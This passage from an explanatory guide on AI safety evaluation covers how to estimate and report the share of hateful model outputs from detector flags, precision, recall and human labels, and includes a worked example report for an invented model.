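The combined score also puts only loose bounds on the failure rate for hate. On claude.ai, 0.47% of responses failed. If each of the 16 areas had the same number of prompts, the failure rate for hate could be anywhere from zero to 7.5%, the rate if every failure were in that area. The card also gives no margin of error for child-safety scores of exactly 100%, although a perfect score from a limited sample is still uncertain.

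In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports only the harder kind of text test, built from cases that earlier models handled badly. It doesn't give the number of conversations or the grader's error rate beside the scores. On prompts that combine text and images, GPT-6 Astra did worse on hate than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the difference was not statistically significant. A small test could miss a real decline, so this result doesn't show that the two models are equally safe.

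OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) came out only a month after the previous card, but OpenAI warns that scores from successive cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Comparing two models requires at least testing both on the same prompts with the same grader.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The table uses the running example, except for the last row, where the detector flags nothing:

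| What the team knows | What it can claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the flagged share | What the detector flagged, with no claim about the amount of hate | The detector flagged 0.80% |
| Precision on these outputs | A lower bound | At least 0.57% |
| Precision on these outputs, and recall from another set | A range that depends on the assumed recall | 0.7% to 1.6%, if recall is between 0.4 and 0.8 |
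| Precision and recall on these outputs, from labelled samples of flagged and unflagged ones | An estimate with an interval | 0.97%, with an interval of 0.7% to 1.4% |
| Human labels for 2,000 random outputs, combined with the detector's flags | An estimate with an interval | 1.0%, with an interval of about 0.7% to 1.3% |
| No flags in 1,000 outputs, and recall from another set | An upper limit that depends on the assumed recall | At most 0.5%, if recall is at least 0.6 |

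A team that knows only precision can move down the table by labelling unflagged outputs, but not by labelling more flagged ones.

A report should include enough detail for readers to repeat the calculation. For the fourth row, it could read like this (the model and the detector are invented):

> In November 2026, Model M answered each of 100,000 prompts once, at temperature 1.0 and with its usual safeguards on. The prompts were a random sample of its users' requests that month. Refusals count as answers. "Hateful" follows the United Nations definition. Detector D, version 3, flagged 798 answers (0.80%) at a threshold of 0.85. Two annotators read 400 random flagged answers and 1,600 random unflagged ones, mixed together, without seeing the detector's scores. A third annotator settled disagreements. They judged 301 of the flagged answers and 6 of the unflagged ones hateful. Weighting these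 results to the full set gives an estimate of 0.97% hateful answers, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 1.4%. The interval does not account for annotators' mistakes. The estimate applies to this version of the model and to requests like these.

If nobody had read the unflagged answers, the result would instead be: "At least 0.57% of the answers were hateful, with 95% confidence. We do not know how many hateful answers the detector missed, so the true share may be much higher. This figure should not be used to rank Model M against other models."
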